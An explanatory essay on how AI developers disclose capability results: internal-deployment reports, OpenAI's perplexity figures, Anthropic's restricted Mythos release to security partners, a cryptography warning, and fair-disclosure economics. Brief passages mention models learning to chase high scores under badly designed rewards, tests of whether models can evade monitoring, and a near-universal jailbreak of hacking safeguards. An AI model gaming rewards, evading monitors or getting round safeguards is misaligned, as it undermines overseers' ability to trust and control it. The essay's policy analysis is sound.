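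Cotra selected the respondents, opened the email by saying she wanted to launch the programme, and didn't make the survey anonymous, so some critics may have held back or not replied. She is also married to Christiano, so she barred his organisation from applying. The survey is reasonable evidence that many specialists in 2023 thought better measurement was worth some acceleration. It didn't ask about publishing a leading company's internal results, which is what developers were arguing about by 2026.

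### Disclosing models used inside the company

Rivals probably most want to know about a developer's unreleased models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report on the models they use for sensitive internal work such as AI research, evaluations and generating training data. The reports would cover capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance, including details such as how long the models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

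Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that some of this would help competitors. Details of a model's family could reveal a new training run well before release. If a company announced that it had moved much of its computing to internal use, others might feel they had to do the same. They therefore propose that developers give details of model families to auditors and regulators first and to the public after a short delay. Developers would report benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

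For computing, the proposal suggests normalised figures, such as the percentage of internal use that goes to unreleased models. In September 2026, Anthropic published a figure of this type, reporting that 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development in one week in July went to safety work (Infobae, *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA*, 2026). Outsiders can judge from this percentage how much priority safety gets, without rivals learning how many chips Anthropic has. But publishing the total later would let anyone calculate the absolute amounts, and a company could choose a week that makes it look good.

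Percentages still show the direction a company is moving in. Anthropic also reported that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. A rival whose figure was 10% would learn nothing about how to raise it, but would have a strong reason to try. Charnock and colleagues would send figures that might intensify a race to regulators, or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements.

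### OpenAI's perplexity figures and Anthropic's reply

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures that AI companies had almost always kept secret. They measure how well each model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a very large body of text. The model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

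log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A lower value means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5 has a value of about 0.99, which means it typically gives the right token a probability of 37%. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they had improved their monitoring of AI to a specified degree.

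Pachocki admitted that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Outside evaluators also learned from them. Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous few years. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that log-perplexity had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly three years of progress had come mostly from later stages of training. A rival could use that finding to decide where to assign its researchers.

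But in this case OpenAI wanted its rivals to know. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models this problem. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each company would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals do. If they can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that another will stop first.

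Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed shared measures but argued that pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) has serious drawbacks as a limit. It does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes later. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

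| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The figures are also evidence against Christiano's guess that reinforcement learning on whole tasks would make little difference. Kaplan warned that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores. Kaplan preferred a combination of approaches, including capability benchmarks, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, embedded auditors, and a delay before a new model helps build its successor.

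The two companies' curves don't show which company is ahead. Each company measures loss on its own data, so outsiders can compare only the curves' shapes, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). This restricts what rivals learn, but it also means the companies can't simply adopt the same number as a limit. Rivals may have learned more from Kaplan's capability scores. These include three unreleased Anthropic models, and the one from November scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

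In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, news like this is most dangerous when the players are close and the race is highly decisive, meaning that the outcome depends on effort more than luck. Kaplan notes that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which suggests that effort pays off predictably and the race is fairly decisive. But Pachocki stresses that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which level, which suggests that luck still matters. No one has measured how decisive the race is. The players in the model also can't agree to stop, which Pachocki's proposal is meant to make possible.

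Such an agreement would need figures that rivals could trust. Pachocki measured perplexity on OpenAI's private code, so outsiders can't repeat the test. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Without verification, a developer could exaggerate its progress and alarm its rivals, as Khrushchev alarmed the Americans. It could also understate its progress and train past the limit while the others kept to it.

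## The view that selected organisations should be informed first

On this view, a developer that fears what rivals or criminals might do with its results should first share them with organisations that can prepare defences, such as software companies and governments. It would give them the new model, or details of what the model can do, before releasing either to everyone else. This temporarily widens the gap between what those organisations and general readers know. Supporters accept this because the maker of a web browser, for example, can fix a flaw in it that general readers can't.

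### From software flaws to AI models

Computer security researchers who find a flaw in a program have long told its maker privately first, and they usually wait, often for 90 days, before publishing the details. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, list three conditions for this to protect users. Attackers must not already know about the flaw. The maker must be able to fix it before anyone else finds it. And most users must have time to install the fix before attackers can work out the flaw from it. AI makes all three conditions harder to meet, because attackers can use it to find flaws cheaply and to turn a fix into an attack within hours, which used to take days or weeks.

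OpenAI applied a similar idea to language models in 2019. It worried that people would use its new model, GPT-2, to mass-produce misleading text, so it published only the smallest version in February and larger ones over the following months. Meanwhile, partner researchers studied the unreleased versions. OpenAI published the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the delay had prevented misuse or had been unnecessary.

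### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the public couldn't use. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never published a card without offering the model commercially. It restricted access because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Willison (2026) agreed that the software industry needed time to prepare, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

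According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, this "head start" went to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Google was a launch partner too, so a release intended for defenders also gave a rival developer the chance to try a model it could otherwise only have read about.

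| | Glasswing partners | UK AI Security Institute | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: system card and restricted access | Could run the model on their own code | Could run its own attack tests | Could read the card and look for inconsistencies |
| By early June: first fixes | Knew which reported flaws in their code were real | Had seen the model break into a simulated network | Could inspect fixes to open-source programs |
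| June 9: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Could use Mythos 5 without the safeguards against hacking | Could test whether Fable 5's safeguards held | Could test Fable 5 on most subjects, but not hacking |

Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws the software's makers didn't know about. The model's card did little to help readers check this. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile blog post, points out that the word "thousands" appears only once in the card's 244 pages, where it refers to something else, and that the cybersecurity section gives no count of zero-days. A separate technical report from Anthropic describes how the model finds flaws.

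Readers could still look for mistakes in the card. The blog post *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest* describes asking an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to check the card's plots, and the first problem it flagged was on page 97. But nobody without access to Mythos could compare the plots with how it behaved.

The UK's AI Security Institute did have access, and it found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated network break-in from start to finish, a chain of 32 steps according to Airbus Protect (2026). The institute has no stake in Anthropic's sales, so this was good evidence that the model could carry out a long attack, at least in a simulation. The test didn't show whether the thousands of flaws were real.

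Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was in a better position to judge. Landolt and colleagues recount that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic was then admitting about 150 more organisations.

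A week later, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company released Fable 5 to everyone and gave partners Mythos 5 without the safeguards against hacking. Outsiders could now test a model of this class themselves, although Anthropic had placed a hidden limit on AI research, which it soon withdrew. *Behold Mythos!* reports that one outside evaluator, Artificial Analysis, ranked Fable 5 first on its main index but 15th on a measure of how often models avoid giving a wrong answer when they don't know the right one.

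But the public release didn't let outsiders check the hacking skill that had led Anthropic to restrict the model. In the company's own tests, the safeguards stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks. No independent evaluation of Mythos 5 was available when *Behold Mythos!* came out. Outsiders could try to defeat the safeguards instead. In a brief early test, the UK institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting round them. General readers learned of that progress from Anthropic, in a footnoted sentence of a long launch post.

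The developer may not keep control over who gets access. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable 5 on July 1. A bank or software company that relied on either model for defence would have been without it in the meantime.

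### False alarms and missing comparisons

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, was sceptical of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview. Khlaaf's two main complaints, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, were that Anthropic gave no false-positive rates, which would show how often the model reported a flaw in sound code, and didn't compare the model with existing automated security tools. Khlaaf also argued that withholding the model even from limited independent evaluation made Anthropic look responsible while preventing experts from checking its claims. Another commentator in the article, Ajder, thought the claims were substantial and didn't see the restriction as "security theatre".

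Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* makes a similar complaint about false alarms. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's findings and agreed with its severity rating 89% of the time. That is impressive, but it doesn't show how many of the model's unfiltered reports were wrong. Researchers testing similar models have found that those that catch nearly every real flaw also report plausible-sounding flaws in patched code.

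Anthropic's partners have since corroborated its claims. Mozilla had no reason to invent 271 flaws in its own browser, and a company that pays engineers to fix a flaw presumably believes it is real. Although the partners received free credits and Anthropic chose which of their results to publicise, their findings are fairly strong evidence that the model can find many real flaws.

They don't give the false alarm rate that Khlaaf asked about, though. Suppose all 10,000 of the flaws that partners found by June were real. If 80% of the model's reports were correct, the partners had to discard 2,500 false alarms. If only 10% were correct, they had to discard 90,000. The published total would be the same in both cases, but a company with two security engineers could cope only with the more accurate model. General readers lack the rough count of false alarms that each partner has from its own work.

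The published total also doesn't show how many of the flaws a cheaper tool would have found. Mozilla's comparison with Opus 4.6 helps, but it covers one program and one older model. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* offers a broader comparison. In its test, 80% of Mythos's reports were correct, but Mythos found only 13.9% of the known flaws (probably 20 of 144, with five false alarms). A model that anyone can download did better on both measures for $4.29 a run, and an older Claude model with the same share of correct reports found 69% more flaws.

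Semgrep sells a competing tool. It also graded Mythos by a different method from the other models, and Mythos was looking for a wider range of flaws. The test is therefore weak evidence that the older model is better, but it suggests that Khlaaf was right to ask for comparisons. A buyer who knew only that 80% of the reports were correct would have had no reason to consider the alternatives.

### The Oracle's Gambit

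In July 2026, Landolt and colleagues proposed a way to calculate how long a head start should last. In their model, a developer chooses how many weeks only defenders can use a new AI system. Defenders have to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a fix, which users take nine weeks to install everywhere. Attackers only have to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Once the fix is out, they can also work backwards from it to an exploit.

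A player can attempt one step a week, and the chance of success depends on which AI system the player has. A step with success probability κ takes 1/κ weeks on average. For Mythos Preview, the paper's estimates are 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a fix and 0.37 for testing it. Shipping always takes one week. An attacker with Mythos Preview therefore needs on average

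1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks

to prepare an attack on a single flaw, while a defender needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 weeks

to ship a fix. The same sums for other pairs of models show why a head start helps.

| Defenders use | Attackers use | Average weeks until fix ships | Average weeks until attack is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 34.7 | 39.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
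| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 10.2 | 11.7 |

Defenders were slightly faster when both sides had GPT-4o. Better models make both sides faster, but they help attackers more, and with Mythos Preview attackers are about three weeks ahead. If attackers have only Opus 4.6, defenders are usually faster again.

In the full model, which also accounts for luck, slow updates and attackers' second route, defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers but hardly benefit when both sides have a good one. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders' total losses barely change, from 13.8 to 13.2. (One unit is the damage an attack does in a week if nobody has installed a fix.) When defenders have Mythos Preview and attackers have only Opus 4.6, attack frequency falls to 0.26 and losses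 fall to 9.5.

The developer wants to protect defenders but loses money while it holds the model back. Its payoff from a head start of W weeks is

U(W) = u(W) − cW,

where u(W) is the defenders' welfare and c is the cost of each week's delay. Releasing the model to everyone at once means a W of 0. The developer can also withhold the model from both sides for the whole 48 weeks that the game lasts. It then pays 48c and defenders get no advantage.

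If the developer loses 0.05 per week of head start (c = 0.05) and there are two flaws to fix, the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, this raises defenders' welfare by 3.48. Subtracting the developer's loss of 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 leaves its payoff 2.28 higher. With one flaw, the best head start is typically 12 weeks.

The success probabilities behind these results are a language model's estimates rather than measurements. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and estimate the probabilities from benchmark results and system cards. To allow for disagreement among the five, they redrew the probabilities 150 times for each of four successive releases. Some head start was best in 80% to 95% of the draws. The redrawing doesn't allow for mistakes that GPT-5.1 would make in all five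 roles. If Anthropic's system card exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do, the estimates probably did too.

The 24-week figure also depends on c, which can't be determined from public data. Landolt and colleagues chose a value from the range in which a limited head start is best. For Mythos Preview, though, some head start was best at every value of c they examined. They describe their result as support for the strategy rather than a precise timetable.

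Landolt and colleagues' model has a single defender, who always gets access. Around 50 organisations had Mythos Preview in April, and a small software company outside the programme was as far behind as the attackers. It still benefited when Apple or Mozilla fixed a program it used, but nobody was fixing its own products. The head start also ends early if another developer releases an equally capable AI model, or if an attacker steals one. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers and differences between defenders to future work.

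The head start Anthropic actually gave lasted nine weeks if it ended with the release of Fable 5. For hacking skills it has lasted much longer. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that 21 weeks after the April card, on September 1, Anthropic was still offering Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners. The same day, OpenAI announced that it would at first let only trusted testers use the most powerful hacking capabilities of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

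### The cryptography warning of December 2026

A developer can also give selected organisations information without giving them a model. Anthropic didn't think this was necessary in July 2026, when it published two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and one on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. Outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme, which takes a few hours. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the AES result was harder to check, because an expert has to confirm that even a computer-verifiable proof proves the right thing.

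OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government first about a more serious discovery. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They consulted the government about what to disclose and when. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard from its American partner through classified channels. Some companies also learned more than the public did. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare: "Yes, we were briefed on something."

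General readers first heard of the discovery on December 2, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. It gave so little detail that readers couldn't tell which research it meant. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on newer, "post-quantum" cryptography, designed to withstand future quantum computers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on December 3 that the discovery was new and valid, concerned different algorithms from those in Anthropic's attack, and posed no immediate threat. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

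In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic added that the weaknesses don't affect the new US post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They didn't name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

Outsiders can't check any of this, but two rival companies and two governments agree that the discovery exists, which makes it credible. Its seriousness is much harder to judge. Whitehouse's agency kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the most important British systems, while the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move. But for many organisations, the missing details make little difference. A bank that uses any of the older algorithms should switch to the post-quantum standards regardless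 of which older algorithm is weak. The warning let defenders act without showing attackers how to exploit the weaknesses, which is what supporters of this view hope for.

The head start could still be short. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others probably can too, and they now know there is something to find. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) notes that the companies appear to be continuing, since they argue in their statement that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Some of the damage may also be beyond repair, because new cryptography won't protect encrypted data that adversaries have already copied. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*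 quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting such data to decrypt later.

### Bitcoin's fall

Bitcoin owners had more use for the missing details than most people. Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, one of the older kinds, and the NSA hadn't said whether it was vulnerable. The Los Angeles Times' *Why a cybersecurity scare sent bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies down sharply* (2026) reports that the price fell about 18%, from above $59,000 on the afternoon of December 2 to $48,260 on December 4.

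On the evening of December 3, bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that the research had not broken RSA-2048, an encryption standard used in online finance. Bitcoin fell another 8.1% the next day. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography rest on different mathematical problems, so the report did not settle whether elliptic-curve cryptography was safe.

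The warning may well have caused much of the fall, and analysts at Citigroup thought the price was consistent with investors worrying about quantum computers. But bitcoin had already dropped from roughly $97,000 earlier in the year, and two days of prices aren't enough to separate the warning's effect from everything else moving the market.

Anyone who knew which algorithms were weak also knew whether bitcoin's owners had reason to worry, and could have traded bitcoin before others found out. None of these reports suggests that anyone did.

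### Regulation Fair Disclosure

American financial regulators restrict selective disclosure for this reason. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Regulation Fair Disclosure in 2000, after listed companies had regularly given important news to favoured analysts and large investors before the public. A company that intentionally gives such people information that could move its share price must publish it at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must publish the information promptly, usually within 24 hours.

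A rule like this for AI capabilities would prohibit most of what supporters of selective disclosure want. OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to tell attackers about the cryptographic weaknesses at the same time as the US government, or tell nobody. The financial rule prevents investors who hear good news early from profiting by buying shares from people who haven't heard it. But when Mozilla hears early about a flaw in Firefox and fixes it, the people who didn't know about the flaw are safer.

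The financial rule also has exceptions. A company may share information early with people who owe it a duty of confidence, such as its lawyers, or who expressly agree to keep the information secret. Defenders could qualify in the same way. CBS News mentions that Anthropic recently became a listed company, so the rule now applies to what Anthropic tells investors about its own business. Anthropic can probably still brief a software company in confidence about a dangerous capability, but it can't show a fund manager an impressive benchmark score early unless the manager agrees to keep it secret.

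Some recipients could use early information both to protect software and to make money. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the Glasswing partners, sell security products, so early knowledge of what AI can do to their customers' software is commercially valuable to them. JPMorganChase has software to protect and also trades in financial markets. Regulation Fair Disclosure covers only what listed companies disclose about themselves, so it wouldn't stop a company that knew about the cryptographic weaknesses from selling bitcoin, though other laws against misusing confidential information might.

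AI developers could inform defenders early if the defenders agreed not to trade on the information and the developers set a date for telling everyone else. Researchers who find ordinary software flaws already follow such deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't announced one for the cryptographic weaknesses.

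## Whether prior knowledge makes a public result more or less useful

In the baseline calculation, a newcomer learns more from a published result than an expert evaluator does, because the evaluator has already run a similar test. But a published fact can also be more useful to someone who has other facts to combine it with.

A public result that repeats what some readers already know privately is a substitute for their knowledge. It helps less informed readers more, so it narrows the information gap. If readers can learn more from the result and private knowledge together than from either alone, the two are complements. The result then helps better informed readers more and can widen the gap, even if everyone reads it equally well.

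A published benchmark score is usually less useful to someone who has already run the same benchmark. When Anthropic published its score of 83% for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the benchmark's maintainer had already measured 81% with the same harness and effort setting. If each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, the maintainer could reduce its error to about 1.2 points by averaging them. A reader who had never tested GPT-5.5 could replace a guess with an estimate that had an error of about 1.7 points, which is nearly as precise as the maintainer's.

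### An announcement that completes what an evaluator knows

Suppose a model's capability is 0, 50 or 100, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. An evaluator's test shows only whether the capability is 50.

Evidence often shows that something is unusual without showing whether it is good or bad. If a model stops working on a long task after a few seconds, it may have found a clever shortcut or given up. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had more than one plausible interpretation.

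Before the developer publishes anything, the general reader expects 50 and has a remaining uncertainty of

1/4 × 50² + 1/2 × 0² + 1/4 × 50² = 1,250.

The evaluator is no better off. If the test shows that the capability isn't 50, 0 and 100 are equally likely, so the evaluator's best estimate is still 50, which is wrong by 50 either way. This happens half the time, so the average squared error is again 1,250.

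Now the developer adopts a policy, known to everyone, of announcing a capability of 100 and otherwise staying silent. If the developer is silent, the evaluator can rule out 100, and the test shows whether the capability is 50 or 0. So the evaluator always knows the capability. A general reader who sees silence knows only that 50 is twice as likely as 0, and expects 33.3. The reader's remaining uncertainty is 555.6 after silence and zero after an announcement. Because the developer is silent three-quarters of the time, the reader's average uncertainty is 416.7.

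| Remaining uncertainty | No announcements | Only 100 announced | Every value announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 1,250 | 0 | 0 |
| General reader | 1,250 | 416.7 | 0 |
| Gap | 0 | 416.7 | 0 |

Both parties know more than before, but they no longer know the same amount. This difference disappears if the developer announces every value, because the evaluator's test then adds no information.

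Whether the gap started at zero depends on how you measure it. The evaluator knew something that the general reader didn't, but couldn't use it to estimate the capability until the announcement. One measure is the average number of yes-or-no questions each would have to ask to learn the truth. By that measure, the general reader starts at 1.5 and the evaluator at 0.5. The policy lowers these to 0.75 and 0, so the gap narrows from 1 to 0.75.

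### Cheynel and Levine's conditions

The example is a special case of Cheynel and Levine's model in *Public Disclosures and Information Asymmetries*. In the model, a share trader has a private yes-or-no signal about a company's value, which can be low, medium or high. Other people buy or sell at random, and a dealer sets the price from the total orders without knowing who placed them. Cheynel and Levine measure the information gap by the trader's expected profit. With the numbers above, the policy of announcing only 100 raises that profit from 0 to 8.3 per share.

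A partial disclosure widens the gap in this model only if the trader's signal is unordered, meaning that a higher value doesn't always make a "yes" more likely. The test for 50 is unordered because it gives a "yes" at 50 and a "no" at both 0 and 100. If the evaluator instead had a test for whether the capability is above 0, it would already reduce the evaluator's uncertainty to 416.7 before any announcement, compared with 1,250 for the general reader. When the developer announces the result only if it is 100, the evaluator's uncertainty falls to 0 and the general reader's to 416.7, so the same policy halves the gap.

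The signal must also be poor at telling high values from low ones, and extreme values must not be too common. For example, a test might always give a "yes" at 50, never at 0, and sometimes at 100. Announcing 100 then increases the trader's profit only if the chance of a "yes" at 100 is below 2/3. If 0 and 100 each had a chance of 1/10 rather than 1/4, the limit would rise to 8/9. The trader earns nothing when the company announces a high value, and this matters less if high values are rare.

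These conditions explain why the baseline calculation can't produce the result. It treats every signal as the truth plus random noise, so a higher test score always indicates a more capable AI model. Cheynel and Levine note that theoretical models of this kind predict a smaller gap after disclosure unless it leads people to gather more information.

A developer that discloses a result only when a model crosses a danger threshold follows a policy much like the one in the example. Legislators might well prefer such a rule to no disclosure, since it cuts the general reader's uncertainty by two-thirds. Publishing the underlying measurement whether or not the model crosses the threshold would inform people better still. In Cheynel and Levine's model, a law that compels companies to announce only bad news can even reduce disclosure, because some managers who would otherwise disclose everything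 can then credibly disclose only what the law requires. This benefits the informed traders who do them favours.

The model also shows a weakness in Regulation Fair Disclosure. Learning that a company's value is "not medium" doesn't change anyone's estimate of it, so a manager could argue that telling a trader is harmless. But the tip becomes valuable once the company stays silent when everyone expected good news. Investors call combining information in this way piecing together a mosaic, and it isn't always legal. Cheynel and Levine recount the case of Richard Moore, a Canadian banker whose friend at a pension fund mentioned working on something "interesting and active" and kept flying to London. Moore saw the friend talking to the chief executive of the company Tomkins at a charity event, guessed a takeover was coming, and bought shares. They rose 27% when the deal became public, and Moore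 had to give up the profits and pay penalties. A developer that briefs selected organisations could likewise tell them something that seems trivial until it publishes the rest.

### Test settings as complements

Knowing how a developer ran a test is probably the most common kind of prior knowledge that makes a public AI result more useful. The blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks* predicts that small changes to the settings, the harness and the scoring method would completely rearrange the top five on most benchmarks. An evaluator whose score differs from the developer's needs to know which of these caused the difference.

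Take the baseline evaluator again, whose test has a noise variance of 25. Suppose the result also contains an error with a variance of 75, because the evaluator doesn't know how much its settings held the model back. The total noise variance is 100, which leaves the evaluator with a remaining uncertainty of

1 / (1/100 + 1/100) = 50.

The developer then publishes its settings but no score, and the evaluator can work out the error and correct for it. The evaluator's remaining uncertainty falls to 20, while the general reader's stays at 100, because a reader with no result to apply the settings to can't learn anything about capability from them. The gap between them grows from 50 to 80. Every quantity here is normally distributed, so public and private information can be complements without the unusual evidence in Cheynel and Levine's model. They can also be complements when a disclosure is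 about the error in somebody's test rather than about the AI model.

Anthropic (2026) corrected its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, changing the description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Few general readers would have changed their opinion of Opus 4.8, but an evaluator that had run the test with the million-token limit and wondered why its score was lower would have had a likely explanation. In the card for Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) later admitted that it had described a change to the grading of the BenchCAD benchmark but hadn't used that change for the published scores. Anyone who had adopted the new grading to match Anthropic's results had been making the wrong comparison.

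Another such detail is that Fable 5 passes some requests to Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis recorded this on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions, and included the older model's answers in the score. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores with those answers and one without. A tester who knows which answers came from Opus 4.8 can separate the two models' results, which a reader can't do from the blended score alone.

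Developers can also give evaluators this kind of information privately. In 2025, METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about its tests of GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its own measurements weren't misleading. Without those measurements, the answers would have been much less useful.

When a developer publishes a score with its settings, the score helps the general reader directly, so none of this is a reason to keep settings secret. The general reader in the example loses nothing when the evaluator improves, and would gain if it published its corrected result.

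### Anthropic's capability index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index uses item response theory, a method that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together. In the usual form of the method, a model with capability C has an expected score of

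1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D, where α measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced its own version, the AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch's public data, but most of the benchmarks are internal. Few benchmarks and models link the two sets of results, so Anthropic warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. It also says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks.

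Anthropic fitted one straight line to its earlier models and another to its recent ones, and divided the recent rate of improvement by the earlier rate. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it put the break. A general reader could learn from this that Anthropic's progress had sped up, though not by how much. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than help from AI, but said it could not publish the supporting details, and it gave external reviewers more detail than it gave the public.

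People who knew how such indices work could do more with the chart. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch describes extracting the scores from Anthropic's hard-to-read plot and using them to predict how long a task each model could complete. The consultant used only public information, but had to know how scores on Epoch's index relate to METR's measurements of task length.

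Expert readers still disagreed about what the chart meant. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz recounts that Ramez Naam converted the scores to Epoch's scale and found that Mythos Preview was above the trend for Claude models but not for the industry. Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the conversion was meaningful. Mowshowitz thought it was, but considered earlier Claude models the right comparison because Mythos presumably shares their weaknesses. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also cites outside estimates that Mythos is on trend in the public index, which combines 37 benchmarks.

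Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that Claude models tend to do better on programming tests, and worse on mathematics, than their overall index scores would predict. An index with many programming tests would therefore inflate their scores. The list of benchmarks in the AECI, which Anthropic has not published, would complement this knowledge, as the settings of a single test would. Epoch could use the list to estimate how much the choice of tests affects the AECI, but the list alone would tell a general reader almost nothing about Claude.

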